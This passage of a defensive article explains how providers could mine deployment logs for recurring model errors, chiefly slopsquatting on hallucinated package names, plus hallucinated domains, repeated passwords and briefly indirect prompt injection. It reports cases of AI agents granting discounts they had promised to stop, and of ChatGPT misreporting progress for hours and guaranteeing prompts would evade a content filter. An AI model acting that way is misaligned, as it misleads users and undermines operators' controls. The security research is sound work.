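# Mining deployment logs for recurring model errors that attackers could exploit

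## What does mining deployment logs for exploitable errors mean?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeat some of their mistakes. Willison recounts an early case in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, which repeatedly gave a command to install "huggingface-cli", a software package that did not exist. Lanyado then published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months; an attacker could have published a harmful one just as easily.

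Mining deployment logs for exploitable errors means searching the logs in bulk, rather than reading single conversations, to find mistakes that recur in the same form and that an outsider could use for gain or to cause harm, ideally before any outsider does. A deployment log is the stored record of what users and agents sent to a released model, what it answered and which tools it called. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, running commands or fetching web pages.) The company that runs a model is well placed to notice these mistakes because it holds many of the conversations in which they occur.

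Lanyado had no logs and used probing instead, which means sending a model many prompts of one's own to see which errors it repeats. Most of the public evidence on exploitable errors comes from probing, since providers keep their logs private. Probing shows that a model can make an error, but not how many real users have encountered it.

### What a log holds

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* is a fair guide to what deployment logs contain. It lists fields from an open standard that developers use to record what their software does. Providers' internal records may differ, but the list covers what an analyst would want. It has fields for the developer's instructions to the model, the input and output messages, each tool call with its exact arguments and result, an identifier that links the messages in a conversation, and scores from an automatic evaluator.

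Suppose a coding agent tries to install a package that does not exist. The log would contain the user's request, the model's install command, and very probably the error message, because the agent normally feeds a failed command's output back to the model. An analyst could search for that error message without knowing any package names in advance.

The standard records the model the customer requested separately from the model that answered, since the two can differ. When Churilov (2026) probed DeepSeek's public interface for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, he used a label that nominally meant version V3.2, but the response data named a different model. An outside prober in this situation can't be sure which model made an error or whether that model is still in service, but the provider can.

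Ratings are another part of the record. Under an archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy, the company would store the entire related conversation when a user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* preserves the September 2026 wording, under which the company "may" store it. Account data let an analyst distinguish one person who asked the same question a hundred times from a hundred people who met the same error.

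No analysis covers all traffic, though. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast model misbehavior. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those exclusions were reasonable for the study's purpose, but they would be a serious gap in a search for nonexistent packages, because coding agents and other companies' software are where a model's install command is most likely to run without anyone reading it.

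Developers usually look for a model's faults in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and in red-team transcripts, which record someone deliberately trying to make the model fail. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release tests as drawing on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", and add that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Logs of real conversations mostly avoid both problems. They also show what happened after the model answered, such as a failed command, a complaint or a second attempt. Logs have no answer key, however, so a person or program has to decide whether a given answer was wrong.

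The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured error rate. Churilov gave the same five models two sets of artificial prompts and measured what share of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The share was 2.28% to 3.10%, depending on the subset, for questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and 4.79% to 5.44% for questions that another model wrote. Churilov treats the Stack Overflow figures as a lower bound for real use. That may be right, but people instructing a coding agent in 2026 may not write much like either set, so checking it would require deployment logs.

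Mining logs can also reveal errors that the analyst didn't know to look for. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for grouping Claude conversations by topic and contrasts it with evaluations and red teaming, which both depend on knowing what to look for. Nobody would have written a test for "huggingface-cli" before someone had seen it.

### Misuse, error and profit

A user misusing a model is different from an outsider profiting from a model's error. Anthropic describes a clear case of misuse in which a network of automated accounts used Claude to produce spam for search engines. The model worked properly, and the people who ran the accounts were at fault. In the "huggingface-cli" case, a programmer asked a legitimate question, the model gave a wrong answer, and someone outside the conversation stood to gain.

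According to Churilov, the attacker needs only the ability to register packages, which anyone with an email address has, and succeeds "without ever interacting with the developer or the LLM provider". The quoted claim is slightly too strong, because someone must first sample models to see which names they produce, and for a model that only its provider runs, this means sending the provider prompts. But those prompts can be ordinary programming questions, so the attacker need not look unusual, and the victim has broken no rule. Abuse monitoring, a provider's checks for users who break its rules, therefore has little to detect in either one's use of the model.

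### When an error is exploitable

A recurring error is a mistake that a model makes again, in the same recognisable form, for different users or prompts. An exploitable error is a recurring error that an outsider can predict and turn to gain or harm. This is narrower than the usual notion of a vulnerability, which Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define as a weakness that someone can exploit or that can be set off by accident. For an error to be exploitable, four things have to hold:

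1. The error recurs.
2. An outsider can predict it.
3. The outsider can control something that the error points to, or can use something that it grants.
4. Someone, a person or an agent, acts on the output.

The best-known evidence on recurrence comes from artificial prompts. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked them for nonexistent packages. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the team then reran 500 prompts that had produced such names ten more times each, and 43% of the names came back on every run. The definition sets a harder test than repeating one prompt, because an attacker wants a name that turns up for many people who word their questions differently. Deployment logs could show directly whether a name does.

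Predicting these errors costs little. Churilov found 104 nonexistent package names that all five of the 2026 models produced, out of 2,282 distinct names, and puts the cost of a comparable sweep at about $1,160. An attacker who does not know which model a victim uses could start with those 104.

Many errors can't be exploited because an outsider can't take control of the address or name the model gives. In June 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks published *Phantom Squatting*, by its research team Unit 42. The team put 685,339 artificial prompts about 913 brands to two models and collected the web addresses in the answers. More than 800,000 addresses led nowhere. About half were nonexistent pages on real websites, where an outsider cannot add a page. Another 39.5% were invented subdomains, which Unit 42 describes as lying under existing domains, and 10.8% were on unregistered domains.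 (Unit 42 also counts some 250,000 domains open to registration. The 10.8% comes to fewer than 90,000 addresses, so many of the "existing" parent domains must have been unregistered too.) Package names have similar limits. Four of the 104 names in Churilov's set belong to a namespace that the Ember software project owns, where no outsider can publish.

Some errors give the attacker something directly instead of pointing to something the attacker could register. For example, a customer-service agent might reliably approve refunds outside the company's policy when a request contains a certain phrase. An attacker could then get money by using that phrase in a refund request. Natanzi and Tang make the general point that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

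The hardest thing for outsiders to establish is whether anyone acts on the output. Eriksen, who works for the security firm Aikido, searched GitHub and found the nonexistent package "react-codeshift" in instruction files for coding agents in 237 public repositories (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). He registered the name in January 2026 and watched the downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch it, and then one to four a day. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but it is based on a dozen downloads over five days. A provider whose agents had run the command could have looked it up in its logs.

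A model error can be recurring and predictable but still be of no use to an attacker. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports from logs of production traffic that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. This habit, which is arguably a matter of taste rather than an error, was predictable because the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblins. Anyone could have made the word more likely by choosing that setting. But a goblin in a metaphor doesn't refer to anything an outsider could own, doesn't grant anything, and doesn't lead readers to act.

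In March 2026, both models Unit 42 tested invented addresses on a nonexistent domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. The error recurred even at the setting that makes answers least random, so it was predictable. The domain was for sale, and 23 days later somebody bought it and put up a site to steal card details. Unit 42 doesn't show that a chatbot led any victim to the site, and the buyer may have picked the name simply because it looked convincing. The danger is still real, because people who ask a model for a login page usually intend to log in. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* cites tests by the security firm Netcraft, from the period of GPT-4.1, in which 34% of the login addresses that models supplied did not belong to the brand in question.

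### Who triggers the error

Most of the errors described so far are user-triggered. The model makes them while serving ordinary users, and the attacker prepares to exploit them and waits for them to happen. An attacker-triggered error is one the attacker causes with their own input. The standard example is indirect prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang explain that in this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that later reads them treats them as orders.

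The distinction matters because a log records what people happened to send, which makes it the right place to study user-triggered errors. If a nonexistent package appears in a thousand conversations, roughly a thousand users or agents have already encountered it, and the count gives some indication of how much an attacker would gain by registering the name. An attacker-triggered error may depend on a string that no ordinary user would ever type, so it can be absent from a hundred million conversations and still work every time for the person who found it. Logs may reveal such an attack once it has begun, but finding no trace of it beforehand is very weak evidence that the error doesn't exist.

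Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Eriksen traced every copy of "react-codeshift" to a single batch of model-written instruction files from October 2025. The name spread because other people copied those files, regardless of whether the model would have produced it again, and the agents that tried to install it were following their instructions correctly. If an attacker had planted the same line, the error would count as attacker-triggered, but the agents' logs would look the same.

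The provider has the better view of user-triggered errors, and almost no one else has access to it. A business that builds a product on a model can record only its own traffic. But an attacker may not need that access. Spracklen and colleagues assume an adversary with only the same access to the model as the victims, and that was enough to find the names. Probing is also becoming more systematic. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that, without using logs, found failures in both proprietary and open-weight models and sorted them into clusters. In the log searches described above, Anthropic was looking for users who broke its rules and OpenAI for a verbal habit, not for exploitable errors. The practical question is whether a provider that searches its logs can find exploitable errors that probing would miss, or find them early enough to act before someone with a list of prompts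 and about a thousand dollars finds them too.

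## How does a repeated model error become an attack?

Slopsquatting is the best-documented way to exploit a recurring model error. An attacker registers a package name that models hallucinate, and people or agents who trust the model's answer then install the attacker's code. The attack works because programmers download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where newcomers can publish under most unclaimed names. A single command downloads whatever the registry holds under a name.

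### The six steps and what they cost

Churilov divides the attack into six steps. The attacker carries out two of them and waits for the other four.

An attacker first samples one or more models and lists the nonexistent packages they mention. Churilov's sweep of five models cost roughly $1,160. The two Anthropic models accounted for $629 of that, while DeepSeek's model answered the same prompts for $11.11. DeepSeek's model produced at least 344 nonexistent package names, since it shared that many with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Looking the names up is free, and Churilov's first round of registry checks took 81 minutes, even though he used two methods for every name and sent each server at most one request per second.

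Next, the attacker publishes a malicious package under each promising name. Uploading is free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. However, PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm rejects names that look too much like existing ones. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen ran into npm's check when he tried to claim several unregistered names, and he points out that it can't catch an invented name that doesn't resemble an existing one. The attacker also has to write the malicious code, but only once. In a campaign described below, one operator used the same 259-line program through four waves of packages and changed only two lines.

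The other four steps happen on the victim's side. A developer asks a model for code, the answer refers to the hallucinated name, the developer's package manager downloads the package, and the attacker's code runs. npx, a tool that fetches and runs a JavaScript package with one command, shows the package's name and version and asks whether to proceed. This prompt offers limited protection because it doesn't show who published the package or when. Eriksen is surely exaggerating when he says he thinks everybody types "y", but an agent with permission to install packages may not ask anyone.

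Inspecting the package after installing it is too late, because npm automatically runs any "preinstall" script in a package before the installation finishes, according to Koi Security, a company that scans software packages. The script has the same access to files and passwords as the person who ran the install command.

### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues set the baseline, using artificial prompts and models from 2023 and early 2024. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were programming requests that a Llama 2 model generated from descriptions of popular packages. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those also in JavaScript, collecting 19,200 answers per model in each language, for a total of 576,000 code samples. The answers contained 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of these did not exist. The average rate of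 nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

These rates must mostly reflect package names that the models gave in response to follow-up questions, because only 7% of the answers contained an install command. Python code alone does not reveal which packages it needs, since a package and the module inside it can have different names. So the team gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it required. The team also asked which packages the original task would require. This fairly imitates a programmer who gets an error and asks for help.

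Their repetition test covered four models and Python only. In it, 43% of hallucinated names came back on all ten reruns, the figure people usually quote, and 39% never came back. Since few names came back only some of the time, an attacker can discard the one-off names by asking the same question a few more times. Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem, because a persistent hallucinated name is often the model's most likely output. When the team restricted the models to their most likely words in several ways, the rate of hallucinated names rose slightly, by 1.16% on average.

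Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November 2026 he checked the package names in them against the live registries. He counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. He also compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so that a name somebody registered after the answer still counted as hallucinated.

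| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Answers with at least one hallucinated name | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by one measure and best by the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The second measure is arguably more useful to an attacker, since it is closer to the chance that a given request exposes somebody to a hallucinated name.

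These figures come from the paper's fourth version, which replaces all earlier ones. The older versions reported 127 names common to all five models and 53 that an outsider could register, and both numbers still circulate. Much of the correction concerns correct Python code that had been counted as wrong. For example, a programmer installs "Pillow" but imports it as "PIL", and a naive check treats "PIL" as an invented name. Removing such cases, along with names that no registry would accept and packages that already existed, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Searches of deployment logs for nonexistent packages will produce the same false alarms.

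All five models fall between the best model of 2024, at 3.59%, and that year's commercial average. So the leading models had barely improved on this error in two years, while DeepSeek's open-weight model had caught up with the commercial ones. The two studies used the same prompts, but the comparison is still inexact. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas the 2024 team queried the models afterwards. The prompts had also been public since January 2025. If the newer models were trained on them, their true rates are higher.

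Both studies found more hallucinated names for recent topics than for older ones. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' training cutoff. But the "recent" prompts date from 2023, well before anyone trained the 2026 models, so the cutoff can't explain Churilov's result. Perhaps the models had less text about those packages to learn from.

Neither study tested agents that can look things up. Park's *Slopsquatting* examined coding agents with web search and found that they still invented packages, though fewer. Small models that people run on their own computers invent packages more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some with little more than a billion parameters. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could draw on retrieved reference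 material. Users of such models face roughly the same risk as users did in 2024. No provider holds a log of their conversations, so log mining would not help them directly.

### The names that all models share

All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names are less than 5% of the distinct hallucinated names but account for 42% of all hallucinated mentions (2,699). An attacker who registered only these names would therefore cover a large share of the mentions with little work, though some names are unavailable. Outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names when the security company Socket reviewed them, and the current number for PyPI is unknown.

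The average shared name appeared about once in every 7,700 answers. If a service gave a million answers a day to coding questions like Churilov's, such a name would come up about 130 times a day. If one mention in a hundred led to an installation, which is a guess, the attacker would reach more than one new machine a day.

Churilov proposes two causes for the shared errors. The first is shared training data. If tutorials and forum posts call a package by an informal name, every company that trains on them teaches its model the same mistake. The second is that models overgeneralise naming conventions. For example, the web framework Ember ships modules with names such as "@ember/service" inside its main package. These names follow the pattern of separately installable packages, so the models treat the modules as packages that can be installed separately.

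He did not test either explanation, and they are hard to separate because models learn naming conventions from the same public text. His overlap figures suggest that a model's maker affects which names it hallucinates less than one would expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, shared only 17.6% of their combined hallucinated names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from companies on different continents, shared 34.2%. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from the name of a registered package, which would fit either explanation.

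Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, offer some further evidence from 300 prompts they wrote themselves. When a small Llama model kept producing suspect package names, they passed the request to a larger Llama model, which also failed in about 84% of cases. They conclude that a backup model should come from a different family. That is sensible advice, but the result may reflect hard prompts as much as shared training, because the larger model received only requests the smaller one had failed on, and over a third of the original prompts were deliberately tricky. The 84% figure also counts failures on the same prompt, whether or not both models produced the same name.

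About half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. The detector judged these mainly by the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to a GitHub page, so it probably flagged some legitimate but neglected packages too. Even so, checking whether a package exists won't catch a hallucinated name that somebody has registered. Once an attacker publishes the package, installations succeed, and deployment logs no longer record the failure that would reveal the error.

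### What happened outside the laboratory

The evidence for the real cases comes from download counts, code searches and malware reports. None of it comes from a provider's logs, so the model's role in each case is partly guesswork.

Lanyado describes the 30,000 downloads of "huggingface-cli" as authentic. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that nobody knows whether those downloads resulted from generated code. Some probably came from people following written instructions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba's installation guide for its GraphTranslator software told users to install the package.

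Another reason for doubt is that the real huggingface-cli tool comes in a package with a different name, so a person who knows the tool could easily guess the wrong install command without a model's help. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* shows how common such mistakes are. He searched npm's documentation and scripts for commands that pointed to unregistered packages, and claimed 128 of the names. They drew 121,539 downloads in seven months, some of them from scanners. Three names accounted for 79% of the total, and in each case a real tool existed under a similar or longer package name. An attacker could have collected this traffic whether a person or a model had made the original error.

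The model's involvement is much clearer in the case of "react-codeshift", a name that blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Every copy comes from one batch of model-written instructions. According to Eriksen, somebody had published this batch of 47 files, apparently without review. About a hundred of the 237 repositories were copies that kept the original file path, one user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. Such copies are as useful to an attacker as new hallucinations, and perhaps more useful, because they remain in place when the provider releases a corrected model.

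The npm package "unused-imports" delivered working malicious code. It belonged to PhantomRaven, a campaign that comprised 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads by the time Koi Security discovered it in October 2025. The package itself held only a harmless greeting, but its requirements included a second package at an outside web address. npm fetched that second package during installation and ran its script. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the result as a program that steals access tokens. The outside address let the operator replace the code at any time without publishing a new version.

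Koi Security says the operator chose the names to exploit hallucinations, and that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. Its report includes no model output to support either claim. The genuine package is "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", and ESLint lets users omit the "eslint-plugin-" prefix in their settings, so people could leave it off by mistake as easily as models could. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, also use the word slopsquatting, but describe some of the later names as a bet that developers would leave off a prefix. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, concedes that nobody can prove what the attackers intended with the names. The fake package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, which Durnas says could come from AI recommendations, other packages that depend on it or outdated documentation.

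The word "attacker" may be wrong here, because the operator told Misal and Raj that the campaign was security research meant to show companies that their build systems were vulnerable. Misal and Raj had compared the code from all four waves and found that it collected email addresses and system details but apparently no passwords or tokens, which contradicts Koi Security and OSV. They softened their article as a result. They had originally objected that the campaign gathered far more than a demonstration needs, did not notify the people affected and used more than 50 disposable accounts. Those objections still seem right to methodical readers of the code.

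In August 2026 someone flooded npm with malicious packages, and the reports again mentioned hallucinations. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* makes the connection in its title, but the article says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 and describes what looks like automation, with recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" joined to other words. A short script could generate such names without a model. The names looked like hallucinations, but this evidence doesn't tie them to any model's answer. An easy test would be to ask a few models about payment software and check whether they suggest these names.

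Churilov's data include a better candidate. Within about six months of his test, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 hallucinated names, and one of the new packages carried malware. The model produced that name before the malware appeared, as an attack of this kind requires, but whoever registered it may have chosen the name for another reason. The contents of 22 of the other packages are unknown, and defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names.

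He also found that the models suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already removed malware. Models can therefore point users to names that attackers have already used. The malware came before the answers he collected, so these cases can't show that hallucinations attracted it.

Every step of slopsquatting has happened in at least one of these cases, but none of them documents the whole sequence, in which a model invents a name, someone deliberately registers it, and a victim follows the model's answer and is harmed.

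### The same pattern beyond packages

Attackers can register the package names and web domains that models hallucinate, but they can also exploit repeated errors that involve nothing to register, such as predictable passwords. In 2026 the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It received only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Properly random passwords of that length would almost never repeat. The repeated password looks strong to a person, and ordinary password checkers rate it as strong, but an attacker who has asked the model the same question would try it first.

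This is a user-triggered error, and the evidence for it comes from artificial prompts. The attacker needs to guess that the victim used a model, and preferably which one, but adding a few hundred likely passwords to a list of guesses takes almost no effort. The risk is greatest when a coding agent sets a database password on its own and nobody reviews it afterwards. A provider could easily count repeated passwords in its logs, but doing so would mean handling some of the most sensitive text in them.

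Insecure defaults in generated code work in much the same way. Suppose a model often writes the same placeholder for the secret key that a website uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who knows the placeholder can forge a login on every site whose developer forgot to change it. Spracklen and colleagues cite early research on GitHub Copilot in which 40% of generated programs contained a weakness from a standard list of the 25 most dangerous types. That research used tasks where such a weakness was likely, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday requests.

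An overall percentage of insecure programs also doesn't measure how often the same weakness recurs, which is what makes an error exploitable in the sense used here. When thousands of programs have the same flaw in the same form, an attacker can write one scanner and run it against the whole internet. The attacker would have to examine each program separately if the flaws were all different.

An attacker can also trigger the error directly, rather than wait for the model to make it for somebody else as in the cases so far. Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, is an example. The company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.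 When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The evidence comes from a small but real deployment, whose customers were staff who knew they were dealing with an experiment. The error still meets the conditions for being exploitable: the agent gave in to customers repeatedly, they could learn what worked, and it had the authority to grant what they asked for. An attacker would only have needed to send a polite message, without registering anything or relying on anyone else to act on the output. The possible gain depended on what the shop let the agent sell or give away.

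As with other attacker-triggered errors, a log may contain no trace of the weakness until somebody exploits it. The log is still useful after the first loss, because another customer may try the same argument. But there may not be any single message that breaks a rule, and customers often ask for discounts for honest reasons. An analyst would have to compare many conversations to notice that the same kind of request keeps succeeding.

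## How are recurring errors found in millions of conversations?

To find exploitable errors in its logs, a provider has to sample conversations, look for signs of error, describe each error in a standard form, group the matching descriptions, count the users affected, and rank the groups by what an attacker could do with them. No company appears to have published an account of the whole process. Anthropic and OpenAI have described systems that carry out the middle steps, and outside researchers have tried individual steps on public chat records and artificial tasks.

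### Drawing the sample

How an analyst samples conversations affects which errors turn up. Anthropic used two methods for Clio, its tool for grouping Claude conversations. The first picks the model's answers at random and keeps only the latest one picked from each conversation, which favours long conversations. The second picks conversations at random, regardless of length. The first method suits a search for package names, because long coding sessions contain more install commands, but it would probably overstate the share of conversations that contain an error.

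An analyst can also narrow the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on only those. To find hallucinated packages, an analyst could start with a plain text search for install commands, which needs no model.

Anthropic estimated that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in each. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) argues that having a language model read every agent run is too expensive at production volumes. Agent runs are longer than the conversations in Anthropic's estimate. Reading a million sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $25,000 at the 2024 price Anthropic assumed, which is a lot for a small software company but not for a company that trains models. Taxi, which the company Rival built for debugging agents, avoids most of this cost by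 searching the text of every step directly, grouping similar steps automatically, and using a generative model only on what is left.

### What users do when an answer is wrong

The most direct sign of an error is a user pointing it out. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. One of these was WildChat, which holds about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback. Most of it was negative, meaning that the user rephrased the request, objected to the answer, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. When GPT-4o-mini was given whole conversations and asked to find the feedback, it caught only 35.9% of the messages that contained it, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were correct.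 Newer models would presumably do better.

Many corrections reflect what one user wants rather than an error by the model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan. They had a model judge each piece of negative feedback in a set of real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

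Repeated requests are even more ambiguous. One user in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more. The paper classifies the last message as another attempt at the same request, but the user may have liked the ideas and wanted more.

A user who leaves may have given up. *TRACE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in agents, gives an abrupt end to a session the same full weight as a thumbs down. That may work for some agents, but it would cause many false alarms in an ordinary chat product, where leaving after one answer is normal. Potts and Sudhof (2026) found in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that 63% of their WildChat conversations had only one user message.

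Potts and Sudhof also give the best public estimate of how many errors pass without complaint. They had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found a failure in 62,557. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%; the other 9% were mixed. Some of the silent users had probably noticed the problem and left, while others accepted a confident wrong answer.

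The 79% figure should be read cautiously because the 63% failure rate suggests that the grader counted small shortcomings, and a person who sends only one message can't complain in the conversation. The invisible share fell to 50% in conversations with several user messages. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, presumably because code that doesn't run is easy to notice.

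Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that finding is uninformative because there was no user to react to the new answers.

### OpenAI's search for worsening sentiment

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched real ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Reasoning models first looked for conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened, which may happen without any complaint. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence, and grouped the problems by theme. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

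This helps a provider decide where to look first, but it could still leave most errors unexamined. If sentiment worsened in a hypothetical 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all breaches.

Sheahan gives seven examples. When a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, ChatGPT insisted on a different, weaker earthquake that it had found in outdated sources. It promised another user to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and misreported its progress for hours. It wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. It guaranteed that the prompts it wrote would get past a content filter, and it ended almost every message in one conversation with the same offer to continue. It also coached a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and polished a message asking someone for a gift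 card, possibly as part of a romance scam.

Sheahan compares these cases with the Model Spec and does not screen them for exploitability. Most look useless to an attacker, since they offer an outsider nothing to register and nothing of value. The earthquake case comes closest to being exploitable, because someone who controlled a source ChatGPT relied on could mislead the people who asked. The gift card case is misuse, because the possible wrongdoer was the user.

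OpenAI compared models as judges on a test set drawn from production conversations and red-team exercises. The set contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and OpenAI compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 was better than the older o3, and o3 was better than o1, at both finding real problems and rating them. Using a stronger model improved the ratings more than letting a judge think for longer.

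The method also reproduced known differences between models, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. This is reassuring, although users had already noticed and posted about these differences. Hallucinated packages are harder for the method to find. A user may be annoyed when the installation fails, but once an attacker has registered the package name, the command works and the user has no reason to be annoyed.

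### Failed commands, outside records and graders

Failed tool calls can be detected even if no one reacts to them, but agents often fail for mundane reasons. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of artificial tasks, command-line tools made up 79.8% of the agents' tool calls. Errors in the command or script caused 53.3% of their failures, and missing files or other resources caused 27.3%. Attempts to install a nonexistent package would be a small share of these failures.

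A text search for the package manager's standard error message can find that group. But pip's message, "No matching distribution found", also appears when a package exists but has no version for the user's system, so the analyst still has to look up the name.

Searching for failed commands also misses any error that doesn't stop the program. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 test runs of agents built on seven frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests despite a security omission. Such an insecure default would leave no error message in a log.

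The most dependable sign that a model has hallucinated a package name is that the name is missing from the public registry. Churilov developed his procedure for probing models, but most of it would also work on logs. It extracts names from install commands and import statements, drops file paths and standard library modules, and looks up the rest. If his two lookup methods disagree, the name counts as unknown rather than hallucinated.

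A program for searching logs would have to catch more than Churilov's, which reads only the first package in a pip command and ignores requirements files and newer tools such as uv and pnpm. Searching logs can also produce false positives that probing largely avoids, because many companies use private packages that aren't on any public registry, and a simple lookup can't tell these from hallucinated ones. The analyst has to check whether the name first appeared in the user's message and files or in the model's answer.

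Some wrong names also pass a check that the package exists. Raj and Sahu found models suggesting "faiss" for "faiss-cpu" and "haystack" for "haystack-ai". Both short names are on PyPI, so users who follow the suggestion install whatever the owner of that name has published.

A grader can look for errors that don't show up in a command or a registry, but it misses some too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with and without feedback from a simulated user. They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer 80.9% of the time when a small model had made the revisions, but only 54.6% when a larger one had. Errors that a strong model can't find without feedback therefore seem hard for a grader to recognise too, though some of those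 questions may just be harder.

A grader would probably accept a hallucinated package name that it would have produced itself. Using a grader from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies hallucinate many of the same names. Letting the grader look names up in the package registry would help much more.

Potts and Sudhof got their graders to agree more often by splitting the task. Three models first tagged each turn for simple signals, such as the user's frustration or the model's acknowledgement of a correction. Claude and GPT-5.4 then judged the conversation from a report of these tags, without seeing the transcript. Their agreement on whether and how a conversation had failed rose from 86% to 94%. Some of this improvement must come from both graders reading the same report, and they can still agree on a wrong verdict.

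### Describing and grouping the errors

The next step is to turn each suspected error into a short, uniform description. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to do this for WildChat conversations. The model returned a label of three to eight words and one sentence about the failure, or "null" if it found none.

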